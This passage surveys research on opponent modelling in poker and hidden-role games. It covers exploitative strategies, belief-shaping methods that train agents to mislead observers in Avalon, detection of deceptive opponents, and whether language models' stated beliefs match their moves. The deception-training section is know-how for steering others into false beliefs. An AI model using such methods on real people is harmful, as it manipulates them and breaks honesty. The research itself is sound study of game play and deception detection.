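Other researchers have built programs that, unlike DeepStack, model the particular opponent they face. Most only predict the opponent's actions. A few also estimate the opponent's beliefs, but the researchers could not always check those estimates against what the opponent actually believed.

### The price of exploiting a mistake

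Suppose the bettor in the one-bet game has the strong hand 30% of the time and thinks the opponent calls only a quarter of bets, instead of the equilibrium half. If the bettor is right, bluffing more often is profitable.

| Share of weak hands that bluff | Average winnings if the opponent calls 25% of bets | Average winnings if the opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| 3/14 (equilibrium) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
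| 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.725 | −0.10 |

Each extra bluff risks twice as much as it can gain. More generally, *StratFormer* (2026) warns that the most profitable response to a fixed opponent can be highly exploitable if the model of that opponent is wrong.

A common compromise is the restricted Nash response. The player assumes the opponent follows the model with probability $w$ and is otherwise a worst-case opponent who knows the player's strategy. In this example, the bettor should keep to the equilibrium if $w$ is below 2/3 and bluff with every weak hand if $w$ is higher.

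The change is more gradual in larger games, and the first steps away from equilibrium can add little exploitability. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) calculated responses to a player who calls far too often in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. With $w$ at one half, the response won 46% of the maximum possible profit and had 6% of the exploitability of the strategy that wins the maximum.

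### Mistakes beyond the lookahead

DeepStack's values assume equilibrium play after the lookahead, so a program that relies on such values can't plan to profit from the opponent's later errors.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* gives an example using Battleships on a two-by-two board, where each player hides one ship in a single square. The opponent fires at random but always leaves the top-left square until last, so a player who shoots first and hides the ship there always wins. When an earlier method looked only one or two opposing moves ahead, it did not find that square and scored an average of 0.25, the same as against a perfect opponent. It found the square only when it looked three moves ahead.

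The newer method finds the square with a lookahead of one move. Like Modicum, it replaces the value function with a choice of continuations. It searches two copies of the game, one with the known opponent and one with a worst-case opponent, and the program isn't told which copy it is in. The worst-case opponent can choose from a list of continuations, but the known opponent has only one, the model of how that opponent plays. The program estimates the values by playing out the rest of the game several times.

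In Leduc hold'em, the researchers compared the two methods when each was certain of its opponent. The table gives average winnings.

| Opponent | Earlier method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Checks or folds in the first round, bets or calls in the second | 1 | 2.3 |
| The same, but folds in the second round when no raise is possible | 1 | 4.2 |
| Bets or calls in the first round, checks or folds in the second | 5 | 5 |
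| The same, with a similar habit of folding | 3 | 5 |
| 1,000 random strategies | 2.48 | 2.54 |

The newer method won more than twice as much from the first two opponents, but only about 2% more from the random strategies. The large gains therefore depend on opponents whose worst mistakes come late. The method also worked on a five-by-five Battleships board, which has more than 10^50 possible sequences of play, and again found that the opponent neglected one corner.

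With only two continuations to choose from in Leduc hold'em, the program couldn't produce an unexploitable strategy even on its most cautious setting. It also received a ready-made model of its opponent, which a program in a real game would have to learn from the opponent's play.

### Learning an opponent's habits

Li and Huang built a program that learns during play by counting how often the opponent takes each action in 12 kinds of situation in Leduc hold'em. It treats a habit as a mistake only when the evidence puts its frequency more than ten percentage points away from equilibrium, and then assumes the smallest difference that fits the data. It computes a restricted response and calculates exactly how much a worst-case opponent could win against it. It plays the response only if that amount is within a limit, set here at 0.15 chips per hand.

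Li and Huang tested the program against 24 scripted opponents in sessions of 800 hands. The table compares it with two alternatives. Gains are in chips per hand above the equilibrium value, measured over the last fifth of each session.

| Strategy | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Program with a budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Equilibrium half the time, best response to the learned model the other half | 0.227 | 2.04 |
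| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The first two strategies used the same method to learn about the opponent and won about the same amount, but the second was over 13 times as exploitable. It played an extreme strategy in half its hands, which was safe only if its model was right. The budgeted program was much safer but won less than a fifth of the possible profit.

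A program that learns its opponent's habits can also learn false ones. One of Li and Huang's test opponents played with an obvious weakness until the program began to exploit it, then switched to the best possible response. The program lost an average of 1.25 chips per hand without a budget and 0.009 with one. The budget limited the program's losses but didn't help it recognize the trick. This kind of trick doesn't work on DeepStack.

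The program's caution makes it slow to exploit opponents whose errors are small and spread over many situations, because it needs many hands to confirm those errors. It exploited one of 12 such opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Hold'em has far more situations to learn about, and it is too large for the program's exact safety check.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) extended an existing poker program, AlphaHoldem, to take earlier hands into account and trained it against a varied pool of weak opponents. It learned to exploit weak play, even by opponents unlike those it trained against, and did no worse against equilibrium opponents. The last result doesn't show that the program is safe, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't punish a player who bluffs too often.

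All these programs model an opponent's actions, not their beliefs. An opponent may call too rarely because they think the bettor never bluffs, or because they have miscalculated the price of calling. The programs would respond the same way to both. The difference matters to someone who wants to cause the mistake, since showing a few strong hands might strengthen the false belief but wouldn't change the miscalculation.

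### Belief as something to steer

To shift another player's belief deliberately, a program has to predict how its actions will change that belief. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) does this for games with hidden roles. In Avalon, for example, two of the five players are spies who try to sabotage the other three.

The program keeps an estimate, $b_t(z)$, of how likely an observer thinks it is that the agent has role $z$. When the agent takes action $a$, the estimate becomes

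$$b_{t+1}(z) = \frac{\pi(a \mid o, z)\, b_t(z)}{\sum_{y} \pi(a \mid o, y)\, b_t(y)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid o, z)$ is the probability that the agent would take this action in role $z$ after seeing $o$. This is Bayes' rule, which DeepStack also uses to update its range. Sane and colleagues go on to calculate how the new belief responds to a small change in the agent's strategy:

$$\frac{\partial b_{t+1}(y)}{\partial \log \pi(a \mid o, z)} = b_{t+1}(y)\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[y = z] - b_{t+1}(z)\bigr),$$

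where $\mathbb{1}[y = z]$ is 1 if the two roles are the same and 0 otherwise.

In the one-bet game, the roles are the strong and the weak hand. After an equilibrium bet, the opponent assigns probability 2/3 to the strong hand, so the derivative of that probability with respect to the logarithm of the bluffing rate is −2/3 × 1/3, or −2/9. If the bettor bluffs a tenth more often, the formula gives a fall of about 0.021 in the probability, and the true fall is 0.022.

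The derivative shows which way a belief will move. A second network, called the critic, takes the agent's own observation and the observers' estimated beliefs, and estimates the agent's expected reward. During training, the program chains up to five belief updates, gives the result to the critic, and adjusts the agent's strategy towards actions that lead to beliefs with a higher expected reward. The reward doesn't favour deception itself, so the agent can learn to hide its role from enemies and reveal it to allies if both help it win.

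The critic is also a belief-conditioned value function. DeepStack's range is common knowledge, so everyone draws the same conclusion from a bet. The fuller version of the new method instead estimates separately what each observer thinks the agent has seen, so an ally and an enemy can reach different conclusions. A simpler version uses the agent's own observation for every observer, which gives something very close to a range.

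Both versions use the agent's real strategy to update the observer's beliefs. The program can therefore represent an observer who is wrong about the agent's role, but not one who misjudges how the agent would behave in each role. It could not plan a trap in which a player stops bluffing for a while to create a false reputation.

Sane and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on the game's reward and with an older method that adds a bonus at every step for misleading observers. Besides Avalon, they used Rescue-the-General, where one side hunts a general whom the other side tries to save, and a coin-collecting game. The table gives means and standard errors.

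| Method | Avalon, % won | Rescue-the-General, % won | Coin game, average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 34 ± 3 | 10 ± 4 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| Bonus for misleading observers | 24 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| Belief shaping, 1 step ahead | 36 ± 11 | 19 ± 7 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| Belief shaping, 3 steps | 42 ± 9 | 21 ± 14 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| Belief shaping, 5 steps | 41 ± 4 | 7 ± 2 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
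| Separate beliefs for each observer, 1 step | 56 ± 5 | – | – |
| Separate beliefs for each observer, 3 steps | 51 ± 1 | – | – |

Only the last two rows show a clear improvement over ordinary training. The other gains are small compared with their standard errors, although Sane and colleagues say the simpler version strongly outperforms both alternatives in Avalon. The clear gains came from modelling each observer separately, which is also where the method differs most from DeepStack's use of common knowledge.

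Looking further ahead doesn't always help, because errors accumulate. If the program's estimates of each action's log probability are off by at most $\varepsilon$, the error in its estimated belief can reach $2k\varepsilon$ after $k$ steps. Sane and colleagues think accumulated error explains the drop at five steps in Rescue-the-General, but the three-step result is too uncertain to confirm this.

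They also prove that shaping an opponent's belief amounts to shaping its behaviour, but they assume that the opponent averages its responses to each role, weighted by belief. Poker players don't have to behave that way. In the one-bet game, the opponent would always fold to a known strong hand and always call a known weak one, so an opponent that averaged these responses would call a third of the time if it believed the hand was strong with probability 2/3. The equilibrium opponent calls half the time, and other opponents might switch abruptly from calling to folding.

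The experiments measured wins and returns, but not what the observers believed. Sane and colleagues describe the belief as a stand-in that the program maintains, and the observers don't have to follow Bayes' rule. The wins in Avalon show that the extra training signal helped there, but they don't show that the observers' beliefs moved as predicted. The agents also trained together, so the method might do less well against players they hadn't trained with.

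### Noticing an opponent who fits no model

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) studied deception from the victim's side. Their simulated agents have explicit beliefs, so the researchers could read those beliefs and see when they were false.

In the main game, a sender receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The receiver expects one of three types of sender. One makes random offers, one tries to keep at least a tenth of the money, and one tries to keep at least half. Rejecting low offers can push the other two to offer more but has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver should accept whatever a random sender offers.

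A more sophisticated sender, which can simulate the receiver's reasoning, exploits this. It starts with a fairly generous offer that a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other sequence. The receiver can't work out what is happening because the senders it considers possible don't include one that models the receiver.

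The receiver can still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues gave it two checks, both based on simulated games against each kind of sender it knows:

- **Is the pattern of offers typical?** The receiver compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than random ones, so a long run of low offers stands out.
- **Is the total reward typical?** The receiver compares its winnings so far with the range it would expect from that kind of sender.

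If no known sender passes both checks, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and rejects every remaining offer. This hurts both players, but a sender who can simulate the receiver will anticipate the threat. In Alon and colleagues' examples, the sender still pretended to be random but had to vary its offers and give more away. The ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

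The same idea would help a player caught in a trap in the one-bet game. Suppose the opponent has come to believe that the bettor never bluffs. The opponent folds to every bet, and so never sees the bettor's cards when the bettor starts betting every hand. But a bettor who is strong 30% of the time and never bluffs would bet five times in a row in only about one in 400 sets of five games. The opponent can reject the old belief from five straight bets alone, without knowing the bettor's new strategy.

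The main drawback of the checks is false alarms. Against a truly random sender, a receiver who accepted everything would average 0.5 per round. Even the loosest checks lowered this to about 0.4, and the strictest almost always raised a false alarm. Against a deceiver who wanted to keep at least a tenth of the money, the best settings doubled the receiver's average from 0.1 to 0.2, while some others cut it by more than half. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how often the receiver meets deceivers, which it cannot know.

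Alon and colleagues report similar findings for a repeated zero-sum game in which only one player knows which of two payoff tables applies, much like the games Aumann and Maschler studied. In that game, the victim responds to an alarm by switching to the strategy with the best worst-case result. DeepStack tries to play such a strategy from the first hand.

### What language models state and what they do

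Language models can state their beliefs, so researchers can compare those beliefs with both the truth and the models' actions. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, did this with a version of chess where a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. From their fourth turn, players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and they can transfer it again later. On every turn, the language model replied with both a move and probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. The opponent was a fixed program that didn't model the language model's beliefs.

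Joshi tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite most thoroughly, across 80 games. It captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, but only one of them was royal. Across all its captures, its average squared error was 0.145, compared with 0.020 for spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces. Nearly all the difference came from the confident captures. If a model gives 70% to the wrong piece, its squared error for that piece is 0.49, whereas an even guess among 12 pieces gives an error of 0.007.

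Captures are a biased sample, since players tend to leave ordinary pieces exposed more often than royal ones. But the model's probabilities were also worse than an even guess across all turns once Joshi excluded the opening moves, when the answer follows from the rules alone. Four other configurations did better on confident captures, ranging from 2 correct out of 14 for GPT-5 mini to 4 out of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These samples are too small to rank the configurations reliably, and they provide little evidence about newer models.

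The model may have had no way to find the royal piece. The opponent transferred royal status at nearly random times, and none of the prediction methods Joshi tried reliably beat an even guess. The model's mistake was therefore overconfidence.

The model's stated beliefs also predicted its moves poorly. It made 91 captures after naming at least two candidates for the royal piece, and in 74% of them it captured a piece it hadn't named. In one game, it gave two pieces a 70% and a 20% chance of being royal, captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the third piece was royal. Someone who saw only the moves might have thought the model had worked out which piece was royal.

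Joshi measured beliefs about a hidden fact. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, instead looked for beliefs about what an opponent was thinking, using agents that played hold'em. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, played up to 100 hands in each of 20 sessions. The agents could keep notes from one hand to the next in half the sessions. They received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

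Another copy of the model graded the notes on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 notes contain nothing about particular opponents, and level 5 notes describe what an opponent thinks of the agent. One level 5 note read, "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through". Agents with memory usually reached level 3, where they predict what an opponent will do in a given situation, and often went higher. Agents without memory stayed at level 0 in all ten sessions, with or without strategy advice.

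Lin and Hou conclude that agents need memory to model opponents. But the grades were based on written notes, and the agents without memory had instructions not to write any. Those agents may have scored zero more because they lacked notes than because they lacked opponent models. The same problem affects the finding that only agents with memory bluffed because they expected a particular opponent to fold, since identifying such a bluff requires a record of the agent's reason for it.

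The evidence from the agents' play is weaker. Agents with memory followed a standard chart of starting hands 67% of the time, compared with 79% for agents with strategy advice but no memory. Their play also seemed to change more after they first labelled an opponent, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Lin and Hou checked 56 labels against the opponents' actual play and found that 55% pointed in the right direction, no better than chance. The agents did tend to give the strongest labels to players who differed most from the rest of the table. All three players were copies of one model, so there may have been little for them to discover about each other.

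Half of *Poker Arena*'s score for reading opponents measures how much a model's actions vary from one opponent to another. For the other half, other language models judge how specific the model's written reasoning about each opponent is. Judging the reasoning as well guards against mistaking random variation for insight, but a specific description can still be wrong, as many of the labels in Lin and Hou's experiment were.

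Lin and Hou checked the labels against how opponents played, not what they thought. A researcher could use their records to test the labels more directly. When one agent writes that a second agent thinks it plays cautiously, the researcher could look up what the second agent had written about the first at that point in the game.
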